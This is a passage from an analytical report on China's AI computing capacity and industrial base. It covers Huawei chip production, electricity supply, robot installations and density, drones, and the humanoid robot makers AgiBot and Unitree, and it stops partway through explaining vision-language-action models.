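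| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei's 950PR does more to relieve the HBM shortage than more electricity could. Before a model answers, it has to process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory speed. Huawei uses the 950PR, which has ordinary memory, for this stage and saves its HBM for producing the answer.

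Chinese factories can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the chips, would take at most 20,000. But many of SMIC's dies are faulty, and JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. These problems slow production and make it more expensive, but memory supply still limits it more.

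Huawei's 2026 chips together have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, including Alibaba, which has reportedly delivered more than 560,000 of one model. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic computing output. That would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, under 5% of Nvidia's output.

Suppose Huawei wanted to match xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which in late 2025 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has better memory. The power figures below leave out cooling.

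| Way to match Colossus | Chips | Power (megawatts) | Share of the maker's 2026 chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 racks | 109,000 | 220 | 2% |
| CloudMatrix, at rated speed | 348,000 | 510 | 23% |
| CloudMatrix, at 60% of an H100 per chip | 458,000 | 670 | 31% |

A Huawei version of this American site would need 670 megawatts in the worst case. Two days of Chinese power-plant construction at the 2025 rate would cover that. Huawei would need almost four months to make the chips, while Nvidia makes enough for its version in about a week. The 1,000 supernodes that Huawei had deployed by September have a combined rated computing speed only slightly higher than that of this one site.

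American companies are now building sites several times larger. A data centre with a gigawatt of GB200 racks would have as much computing power as 4,100 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw 2.3 gigawatts. China could easily supply the extra 1.3 gigawatts, but at this year's rate Huawei would take about 17 months to produce that much computing power, with nothing left for anyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip version by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

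Comparing these chips by calculation speed is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because producing an answer often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. By that measure, the newest Ascend chip may offer as much per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Huawei's total output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.4% of Nvidia's memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

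### Why China sends computing west

Moving electricity from the solar and wind farms of China's north and west to its coastal cities is expensive. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) estimates that solar power costs about two US cents per kilowatt-hour to produce, and that sending it to the eastern industrial belt can easily double the cost. Data is much cheaper to move, so it makes sense to build data centres near the power plants and send the results east by cable.

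The government made this a national plan in 2022, called "East Data, West Compute". Its western hubs include Ningxia, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which have plenty of sun and wind, and Guizhou in the south-west, which has hydropower. Industrial electricity in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the coast, according to a Weijin Research article translated in Rui Ma's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. The National Energy Administration has since said it will closely coordinate the building of computing hubs and large renewable bases in the west, according to China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026).

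Companies are still investing in Inner Mongolia. Li reports that at a conference in August 2026, the cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab signed agreements for 13 projects worth 136 billion yuan ($20 billion) with companies including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon.

In May 2026, China started its first large project to supply data centres directly with renewable power, in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia. The project has 500 megawatts of solar panels, with another 1,500 megawatts of wind power planned. At China's average capacity factor for wind and solar, about 16%, the panels would average 80 megawatts. That could run about 55,000 Ascend 910C chips, not counting cooling. With the wind farms, the project could run about 220,000. The data centres will still need batteries or the public grid on windless nights.

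Subsidies make electricity even cheaper for data centres that use Chinese chips. The price they pay in the national hubs had fallen below 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour by late 2025, according to Weijin Research, compared with an average of 9.1 cents for American industry. At those prices, electricity for a CloudMatrix costs about $274,000 a year, compared with $193,000 for Nvidia racks doing the same work in the United States. Even with the subsidy, electricity for each calculation costs about 40% more in China because the Huawei system uses much more of it.

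Zheng cites a lower price, a Washington Post calculation of about three cents a kilowatt-hour for Chinese data centres. At that price, electricity for the CloudMatrix would cost $147,000 a year and China would have the lower bill. The break-even price is just under four cents. Either way, the difference is small compared with the price of the chips. At 5.6 cents, electricity costs about $700 a year per Ascend chip, while Epoch AI assumes the newest model sells for around $20,000. Electricity won't be the main cost of running AI while chips are this expensive. Xie takes the opposite view, arguing that it is the main cost and that AI companies will therefore soon compete mainly on its price.

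The subsidy makes more sense as a way of helping Chinese chipmakers. It partly compensates data centres for choosing chips that waste power, which gives Huawei more customers. Epoch AI thinks these customers could help Huawei improve its software, because their engineers find faults and have a strong incentive to get the most out of scarce chips. Better software would get more computing out of the same chips. This may be the most promising way for China to turn cheap electricity into extra computing, but it is slow, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

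### Idle centres in a country short of chips

Many data centres built during the boom have struggled to find customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. That July, Reuters put typical utilisation at 20 to 30% and counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

One reason is distance from users. A signal in an optical cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Zhongwei is roughly 1,600 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip takes at least 16 milliseconds. That is too slow for some financial trading and factory control. But the delay hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, and it doesn't matter at all for training. AI should therefore suit the western hubs better than much of the earlier cloud computing did.

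Unsuitable chips are probably a bigger problem. A training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, while many local projects bought small numbers of whatever was available. Software written for one company's chips often has to be adapted before it runs on another's. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli of the chip company Moore Threads says that adapting to each vendor's tools costs developers too much. A centre with a few hundred unfamiliar chips may go unused even while AI companies elsewhere are short of computing power.

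Beijing responded in 2025 by making new projects harder to start. According to Reuters, developers had to show that they had arranged a power supply and would reach a minimum level of use, and local governments could no longer take part in small data centres. The government also planned to build a national network by 2028 to pool and sell the spare capacity. Such a network could help with inference, which is easy to divide into separate jobs, but would do little for training, because chips in different cities can't exchange data fast enough.

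Demand has grown a lot since those reports. ByteDance's models processed 30 trillion tokens a day in September 2025, almost twice as many as in May. In July 2026 Dong Longfei, also of Moore Threads, said that computing power was "in short supply". Dong's company sells chips, but Chinese AI developers have the same complaint. The worst utilisation figures are probably out of date, at least for centres with good chips. Where chips still sit idle, using them is the quickest way to get more computing power, because a centre that goes from 25% to 50% utilisation doubles its output without new chips.

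### When more power would start to matter

For now, abundant electricity lets China run every chip it can get, however inefficient. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips used as much power as those in a CloudMatrix, they would draw about 2.2 gigawatts. Chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200 would need about one gigawatt for the same computing. China can add enough generating capacity in a few days to supply the extra 1.2 gigawatts or so, while a country with a tight grid might have to leave some of the less efficient chips switched off.

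China's electricity surplus would matter more if chip production grew about fourteenfold. Epoch AI considers an optimistic scenario in which Chinese memory production expands very quickly and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, these would draw 22 to 33 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expects American data centres to add 21 gigawatts in 2026, which the American grid is already struggling to supply. At this scale, being able to connect new data centres quickly would be an advantage for China. Newer Ascend chips should use less power for the same work, so chip production would have to grow even more before the surplus mattered this much.

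Some forecasts of Chinese electricity use seem to depend on chips that China does not yet have. Chinese data centres of all kinds used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. Projections for 2030 range from 526 billion, by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, to around 800 billion, the official figure Li gives. Even the lower projection implies that data centres will draw an average of 41 gigawatts more than in 2025. If most of that went to AI, it would run about 28 million Ascend 910Cs, far more than Huawei is likely to make by then except in the optimistic scenario. Ordinary servers and foreign chips could account for part of the growth, but the higher projection looks doubtful.

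Huawei's plans for the 2030s could make cheap power more useful. It intends to stack layers of circuits because it can't get the machines to print smaller circuits. It is starting with its phone chips in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of the most advanced conventional process. Epoch AI expects such a chip to remain less power-efficient than a conventional one, but cheap power makes that easier to accept in China than in most countries.

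But American companies can also use better chips to make up for a shortage of power. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as its Blackwell chips. If they achieve even half that, an American data centre could more than double its computing without a larger grid connection. Huawei can't offer its customers anything similar before the end of the decade.

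## Factory robots and the industrial base behind them

More power plants would help China run more chips, and its factories might help it get more value from the chips it already has. For example, if an AI model finds a better way to build a motor, that discovery is worth more to a country that makes millions of motors. People usually cite industrial robots as evidence that China manufactures at this scale.

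Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. That was 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world's new factory robots. American factories installed almost 38,500, enough to overtake Japan for second place. China installed about nine times as many as that, and more than twice as many as the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea combined.

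Installations in China rose by nearly 60% in 2021, to 268,000, and then barely grew for three years before the jump in 2025, according to Wübbeke's *Industrial robot installations* (2026). IFR expects growth of 5 to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

China's lead varies a lot by industry. The Chinese figures below come from Xinhua's report, and the American figures for individual industries are preliminary IFR counts.

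| Robots installed in 2025 | China | United States | China's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | about 3,000 | 32 |
| Cars | 78,900 | 13,500 | 6 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | about 3,000 | 26 |
| All industries | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9 |

The American car industry is fairly well automated, but the United States hardly competes in electronics, which includes phones and most of the parts in a drone.

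### What IFR counts

IFR defines industrial robots more narrowly than everyday usage does. It counts only automatically controlled arms or similar manipulators that move along at least three axes and that their owners can reprogram without rebuilding (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*). This excludes conveyor belts, single-purpose machines and the wheeled carts that carry parts around a warehouse, though if a cart has an arm, IFR counts the arm. A small, cheap arm that moves circuit boards counts as much as a large one that welds car bodies.

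China had an estimated 2,027,000 robots in use (its operational stock) at the end of 2024, twice as many as in 2021, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That was 43.5% of the world's stock, compared with 9.7% for Japan, 8.4% each for the United States and South Korea, and 6.0% for Germany, according to Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025). Few of China's robots are old enough to be taken out of use, so the stock probably reached about 2.3 million by the end of 2025.

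Outside Japan, IFR estimates the robot stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations, assuming every robot lasts that long. Müller warns that cheap robots, which have become more common, may last less than five years. If every robot in China lasted only five years, the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 1.5 million. Even on this extreme assumption, China would have almost four times the American stock.

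### Robots per worker

Until this year, IFR also ranked China far ahead of the United States in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. It put China's density at 470 for 2023 and 567 for 2024, and many reports cited these figures as evidence that Chinese factories were more automated than American ones.

IFR's earlier figures for China's robot density relied on too low a count of workers. *China's Robot Density is Overstated* worked backwards from those figures and found that they implied only about 37 million manufacturing workers, close to an official count that left out private and rural companies. A national census for 2023 found 105 million, plus 18 million self-employed. IFR has since cut its 2024 robot density figure for China to 166, which ranks it 22nd in the world, according to IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas*. The United States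 has 307, Japan 446, Germany 449 and South Korea 1,220.

The new figure may be slightly too low. Dividing 2,027,000 robots by a density of 166 per 10,000 workers gives about 122 million workers, so IFR now seems to include the self-employed. Excluding them would raise China's density to about 193, still well below the American level of 307. To reach that level with the larger workforce, China would have needed another 1.7 million robots, or almost five years of installations at the 2025 rate, even if none wore out.

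Robot density is the better measure of how far a country has replaced manual work with machines, and China ranks in the middle on it. China leads in the total number of robots, which better indicates how many machines improved software could reach.

### China's share of world manufacturing

China's manufacturers added $4.66 trillion of value in 2023, or 28% of the world total, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*. That was more than the United States, Japan and Germany combined. UN figures in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower* put China's share at 29%, almost 12 percentage points ahead of the United States. But the United States, Japan, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Canada together have a larger share than China, at more than 40%.

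Value added is what a factory earns from its products minus what it pays for materials and parts. Suppose a Chinese factory buys $6 of copper, steel and magnets and sells a motor for $10, adding $4 of value. If an American factory with higher wages makes an identical motor from the same materials and sells it for $20, it adds $14. Its manufacturing output is then three and a half times as large by this measure, though each factory made one motor. Value added also includes America's expensive aircraft and medicines. It is a fair measure of which country earns more from manufacturing, but a poor guide to which could make a million extra motors next year. China makes more than half of the world's steel, for example, well above its share of manufacturing value added.

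Some estimates are higher. The Council on Competitiveness' *Global Manufacturing Power Is Concentrating* (2025) gives China 35%, nearly three times the American share. This figure probably measures total sales, which count a drone's motor when its maker sells it and again when the finished drone is sold. Neither method accurately counts physical goods.

The sources also disagree about how China's share of world manufacturing has changed. Baldwin (2025), in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, finds that it rose rapidly until about 2015 and then levelled off. It fell by almost one percentage point between 2020 and 2022, while the United States' share rose by nearly half a point. Oxford Economics' *Asia Pacific* reports that China's share has risen by more than six points since 2017. Prices may explain part of the difference. If Chinese factories ship more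 goods each year at lower prices, their share of world output can rise by volume while staying flat by value.

### How factories could make AI worth more

The first way is through faster design. A company developing a new product designs a part, has it made, tests it and corrects the design. AI speeds up the design work, but someone still has to make the part. Suppose design takes four weeks and AI cuts that to two. If the company waits four weeks for each prototype, its cycle falls from eight weeks to six, and it can get through a third more revisions in a year. If its suppliers deliver in one week, the cycle falls from five weeks to three, and it can get through two-thirds more, which is twice the percentage gain from the same AI model.

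Guangdong province, in southern China, has this kind of supplier network for electronics. Robeco's *Workshop of the world* says the network's efficiency makes production hard to move elsewhere, even though Vietnam and India present themselves as alternatives. The advantage depends on companies still needing many prototypes. A better AI model might simulate a part well enough to skip most of them, which would favor the country with more compute. Simulation already replaces much of the prototyping for a drone frame or a phone hinge, but it is less useful for problems such as working out why one batch of glue fails in damp weather.

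Factories also produce data. Cameras on a production line photograph good and faulty parts, and a model trained on those pictures can spot the faults. Sensors on a motor can detect the vibrations that come before a breakdown. Such models are small, so export controls barely affect them. But the amount of useful data doesn't grow in proportion to the number of robots, because an arm that makes the same weld a million times produces a million nearly identical records. Companies also have little reason to share their data with competitors.

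The most direct benefit would come from better software for existing machines. By IFR's definition, every industrial robot can be reprogrammed without physical changes. If new software made each robot 5% more productive, China would gain the equivalent of about 115,000 robots, or three years of American installations, while the United States would gain about 20,000. To match China's gain with its smaller stock, the United States would need software that made each robot almost 30% more productive. A lead of three to eight months in AI models seems unlikely to make the improvement per robot six times as large.

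This calculation favors China because it assumes all robots can run the software. Many would first need new cameras, force sensors or controllers, and an owner may not want to stop a working line to fit them.

### How much AI the robots use

Most factory robots today don't need AI. They repeat what Müller calls a task program, a set of instructions for one particular job, until somebody changes it. IFR classifies robots by type, country, industry and application, but not by whether they use AI, so the 354,000 figure measures how fast China is automating but doesn't directly measure its use of AI.

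IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) predicts that wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots will take another five to ten years. It notes that factory work is mostly repetitive and needs millimetre precision at high speed, which ordinary programming handles well. Humanoid robots, supposed to be more adaptable, are still in demonstrations and pilot projects. Robot makers are adding some AI to conventional arms, and The Robot Report mentions semi-autonomous welding as one way they try to stand out from competitors. If a robot can find the seam itself, an engineer doesn't have to program every weld, so it makes sense to automate small batches that were never worth automating before. This could matter a lot for China's smaller workshops, but this use of AI has only just begun.

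"Dark factories", plants with so few workers that they can run with the lights off, seem more advanced. The phone maker Xiaomi opened one in Beijing in 2024. Xiaomi says the plant runs around the clock and can make 10 million phones a year, with machines doing all the key steps and software adjusting the process as it runs. The company sells well over 150 million phones a year, so the plant could make at most 6 or 7% of them. Xiaomi's suppliers also still employ large numbers of people to make the parts.

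A dark factory isn't evidence of advanced AI either. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run one since 2001, where robots build other robots and can work unattended for weeks. It did this with conventional programming and very consistent parts. A dark factory that could switch to an unfamiliar product without weeks of engineering would be new, but Xiaomi's plant was built around phones.

The robots China has installed so far could do nearly all of their present work without advanced AI chips. Better software could improve these machines, so the claim that they make China's AI computing power worth more is mostly about the future.

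### Small drones

Small drones already combine mass production with AI that needs little computing power. A camera drone weighing about a kilogram uses roughly 100 watts to stay in the air. A data-centre chip that draws 1,000 watts would drain the drone's battery in minutes, even if the drone could lift the chip. Designers have to use an on-board computer that draws perhaps 10 watts, which shortens the flight by about a tenth. That computer is powerful enough to avoid a tree, follow a vehicle or keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the radio link.

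The limit applies to every country, so much of America's lead in compute can't be used on board a drone. More compute helps in training the model beforehand, but a model that recognises trucks from the air is tiny compared with a chatbot, and a year-old one will probably still work. After that, success depends on how many drones a country can make and how quickly it can change the design when the other side finds a defence. Ukraine has been making millions of small drones a year, and front-line units have used them up nearly as fast.

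China has the strongest position in both drones and their parts. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, dominates the world market for civilian drones, and nearby companies make the motors, batteries, cameras and radio parts that nearly every other drone maker buys. Ukraine set up assembly workshops quickly, but many of the parts still came from China, and they are hard to replace. After Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the leading American drone maker, in October 2024, the company told customers it would have to ration batteries to one per drone and didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring.

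That delay lasted months, and Skydio survived it. American regulators have since stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which gives domestic makers a protected market while they build up their own suppliers. They will pay more for parts in the meantime. The example also doesn't apply to everything else AI can do. Drones need little compute because their task is narrow. Finding flaws in an enemy's software or planning a campaign across a whole region takes far more compute, and making more motors doesn't help with either task.

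### Price wars and poor returns

China's industrial strength is expensive. CSIS estimates that the government spent at least 1.7% of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than four times the American level. It finds that heavy support often draws too many companies into the same business, where they cut prices until some fail and abandon their investments. People usually call this overcapacity.

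Robot sales are also volatile. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in the Chinese food industry rose 86% in 2024 and fell 37% in 2025, while those in textiles fell 92%, from 5,700 robots to fewer than 500. Chinese companies supplied all the robots installed in textiles in 2024, so any that had expanded to meet the demand would have been in trouble a year later.

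A price war can help a country spread AI by making robots, batteries and sensors cheap for every factory that buys them. The state may accept losses on spare capacity, as it does with its idle coal plants. But a company with thin profits has little to spend on new software or on the months of trial and error that come with it. Some of the benefit of cheap robots also goes to factories in other countries. China's robot exports grew by about 65% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to The Robot Report.

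Overcapacity also makes China depend on foreign buyers. According to Robeco, China accounts for almost a third of the world's manufacturing by value added but only about 13% of its consumption. That gap overstates the dependence, because Chinese factories and builders also buy a great deal, and Baldwin calls China its own best customer. But the United States and the European Union have put tariffs on Chinese electric cars and could extend them to other products.

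The returns on this investment are hard to judge. At least half of China's robots arrived after 2021, but according to Baldwin, the country's share of world manufacturing had levelled off years earlier. Without automation, that share might well have fallen, because wages were rising and the workforce was ageing. Even so, the levelling off is a reason to doubt that more robots will bring a matching rise in economic power. Companies usually automate the easiest and most profitable jobs first, so later robots tend to bring smaller returns unless AI makes the harder jobs practical.

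### Foreign robots and software

Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots in China in 2025. Their share of the market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, then fell to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, by 27%. In 2024 Chinese brands supplied 85 to 90% of the robots in metal and machinery but only 31% in the car industry, which needs large, precise arms that can run for years without a fault. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links the foreign suppliers' growth to high-end uses. Rising demand from car factories can't fully explain that growth, because installations in metal and machinery grew even faster.

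Losing access to foreign robots, parts and design software would hurt China, but less than the chip controls have. Several foreign brands make robots in China, and Chinese suppliers could cover many of the simpler jobs. Precision gears and product-design software are harder to replace. In 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks before backing down. Similar limits on mechanical design software would slow the design cycle that is supposed to be China's advantage. But companies could keep using their existing software for years, whereas a chip shortage gets worse as the number of AI users grows.

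China is still weak in some advanced products. CSIS notes that China's new airliner, the C919, relies heavily on foreign parts, much as its chipmakers rely on foreign machines. A country that excels at mass production can still struggle to build machines that only a few companies in the world know how to make.

### An ageing workforce

China's population is ageing, and IFR expects labour shortages to keep driving demand for robots. Ageing is a weakness, but it also gives factory owners a strong reason to automate. It makes it easier for officials to support them, whereas a government worried mainly about unemployment might want to slow automation.

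Some of the new robots will only make up for missing workers. If China's manufacturing workforce of about 122 million shrank by 1% a year, it would lose about 1.2 million people a year. To keep output level, each of the 354,000 robots installed in a year would have to do the work of three or four people. A robot arm working three shifts could do that, but total output wouldn't grow. If AI lets robots take on jobs that only people can do now, such as threading a soft cable through a housing, it would ease a shortage that ordinary automation can't. China has more to gain from this than most countries because it has more people doing that kind of work.

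### The factories of US allies

The United States doesn't have to match Chinese industry alone. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together had about 1.5 million industrial robots in 2024, compared with China's two million. South Korea has seven times as many robots per worker as China, and Japan and Germany have nearly three times as many. Japan is also the leading maker of robots, so American companies can get excellent ones without buying from China.

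They are buying more robots, but most of the allies are not. Installations fell by 19% in Japan, 11% in the European Union and 1% in South Korea in 2025. If these trends continue, China's lead in robots over all four countries combined will soon grow. The allies also compete with each other and have trade disputes with Washington, so adding up their factories overstates what they could quickly do together.

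Robots are the part of China's industrial strength that rivals can copy most easily. A company in Ohio can order the same robot arm as one in Shenzhen and have it working within months. But it will still wait longer than the Shenzhen company for a custom motor, a mould or a batch of connectors, because the firms that make them aren't nearby and won't move or start up there until there are enough local customers.

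## Humanoid robots from AgiBot and Unitree

A humanoid robot is meant to do many different jobs in places designed for people, so it depends on AI far more than a welding arm does. Two Chinese companies dominate this young market. Unitree, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, became known for four-legged robots and first earned more from humanoids than from four-legged robots in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026). AgiBot, based in Shanghai, finished its 10,000th robot in March 2026 and had built 20,000 by September.

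*China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, 5,168 of them from AgiBot. Other research firms put the total at 16,000 or 18,000. Omdia ranks AgiBot first, but Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) ranks Unitree first, with more than 5,500. By any of these counts, companies shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and about 97% of them came from Chinese makers.

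### Five counts of the same half-year

Estimates of the total for that half-year range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The lowest is from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm (GDN Online, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) and the market research firm IDC (Koetsier, 2026) give figures in between. The two highest are from Chinese industry bodies: the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and a national industry group led by Zhang Feng, who presented its figure at a robot conference in Beijing (廖, 2026).

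| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | From AgiBot | From Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | not given | not given |
| Zhang Feng's industry group (Chinese makers only) | over 40,000 | not given | not given |

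Some of the difference could come from how sources define a shipped robot. According to its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold. Morgan Stanley's analysts count only sales to outside customers, which leaves out prototypes, robots on trial before an order and robots that makers keep. But Unitree's highest figure is only 10% above its lowest, much less than the twofold gap between the highest and lowest counts in the table.

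The definition of a humanoid probably matters more. AgiBot's main factory model has two arms but moves on wheels, and some companies have started selling small, cheap humanoids to families. Without AgiBot and Unitree, the first two counts each include about 5,000 robots, and IDC's includes more than 11,000. For Zhang's figure to be right, other makers would have to account for at least 23,000. His group did not disclose its method, so a total of 20,000 to 25,000 seems safer. Growth has continued since then, with Counterpoint Research counting another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

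The humanoid robot industry is still tiny. IDC estimates that humanoid makers worldwide took in about $740 million in the half-year, while China's manufacturers add more than $4 trillion of value a year.

### Parts from the electric-car industry

A humanoid has dozens of joints. A typical joint contains an electric motor with strong magnets, a reducer (gears that turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement), bearings, a sensor that measures the joint's position and a circuit board that controls the current. The robot also needs a battery, cameras and often lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Electric cars use many of the same or similar parts, which Chinese suppliers already make in huge numbers.

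If a humanoid carries a two-kilowatt-hour battery and an electric car a 60-kilowatt-hour one, the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship in 2026 would need fewer battery cells than 1,700 cars. The car industry has already pushed down cell prices, so robot makers can buy at those prices without waiting for their own orders to grow. Carmakers that build robots can also reuse their own technology. The robot from XPeng, a Chinese electric-car company, navigates with sensors and algorithms developed for self-driving.

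China makes many of the parts used in humanoid robots, but some of the most precise ones still come from abroad. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world capacity at 90% for the magnets in motors, 40% each for precision bearings and position sensors, and 30% for power electronics. One German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of certain ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into exact straight-line movement, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. Unitree avoids some outside suppliers by making its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar.

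The savings are reflected in prices. MERICS lists Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000. The comparison overstates Unitree's price advantage because the G1 is the size of a child, and Tesla doesn't sell Optimus yet. IDC found that the average price of a humanoid robot worldwide fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, though a shift towards smaller models may account for part of the drop.

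Even Chinese humanoids are too expensive for factory work. MERICS reports that they cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities estimates that a robot is worth buying only at 160,000 yuan or less, assuming it has to pay for itself within two years by replacing one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year.

### Tesla and the other American makers

Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Tesla made several hundred a week in August 2026, up from a few dozen in the spring. That is similar to the rate at AgiBot, which took about six months to build its second 10,000 robots, or roughly 380 a week.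 But Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing and data collection, so few of them appear in sales figures. By late summer, China's lead in making humanoids was therefore smaller than its share of shipments suggests.

Tesla has not solved the harder problems of building humanoid robots. The robots' hands break easily, suppliers struggle to maintain quality at high volume, and the robots in Tesla's own factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. In October Elon Musk postponed the first deliveries to outside customers to around the end of 2027 and said the hands, durability and AI all needed more work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla has already installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach that rate.

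Boston Dynamics has begun commercial deployment of Atlas, according to TrendForce. Koetsier argues in *Top 10 Humanoid Robot Companies By Shipments Revealed* that American companies trail in volume largely because they choose to put capability and autonomy first. That may be true of some, but Tesla has been trying for years to make a useful robot and still can't get it to handle unfamiliar tasks.

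### What the robots do

In 2025 more than 85% of humanoids went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). The mix has shifted only slightly since. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and data production still took more than 60% of shipments, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

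Smart Analytics Global gives a very different figure, with more than 70% of humanoids going to "industrial and commercial" uses. It may be counting robots that dance at paid events as commercial, which would explain most of the difference. By Counterpoint Research's split, about 2,900 humanoids went to factories in six months. Chinese factories install that many ordinary industrial robots in about three days.

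Much of the recent growth has come from parks and shops. More than 300 AgiBot robots have performed and led educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin since September, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and another 100 guide shoppers in ASDA stores.

The most advanced factory job AgiBot reports is at Longcheer Technology's plant in Nanchang, where wheeled G2 robots move tablets through audio, radio-emission and other tests on an inspection line. Gasgoo reports that they keep up with the line's normal pace. The work suits the robots because the tablets are rigid and identical, and a testing machine does the difficult evaluation. Robots from UBTech, another Chinese maker, have sorted, carried, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines in car factories. According to MERICS, Chinese humanoids still struggle with fine work such as connecting cables or inserting small parts.

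UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, a 400,000-yuan robot working one shift a day saves 40,000 yuan a year in wages and takes ten years to pay for itself. Working around the clock, it could pay for itself in a little over three years if charging and repairs cost nothing. Buyers who want their money back in two years would still need the price to fall to 240,000 yuan or the robot to work considerably faster.

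Failure rates matter just as much, but makers publish very little about them. IDC says factories are measuring success rates and stability in their trials, but gives no results. Suppose a robot handles a tablet every 30 seconds and a worker has to step in whenever it drops one. At a 99% success rate, a worker looking after ten robots would have to step in about every five minutes. At 99.9%, it would be about every 50 minutes. The robots would save little labour at the lower rate and a lot at the higher one, but a short video would not show the difference.

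### How a model moves a robot

The leading approach to controlling these robots is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which Google DeepMind pioneered with RT-2. When someone tells a robot to put a tablet in a tray, the model takes in the instruction and the camera images. It then predicts the next small movement, such as shifting the wrist two centimetres to the left, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures and the model predicts again, several times a second.

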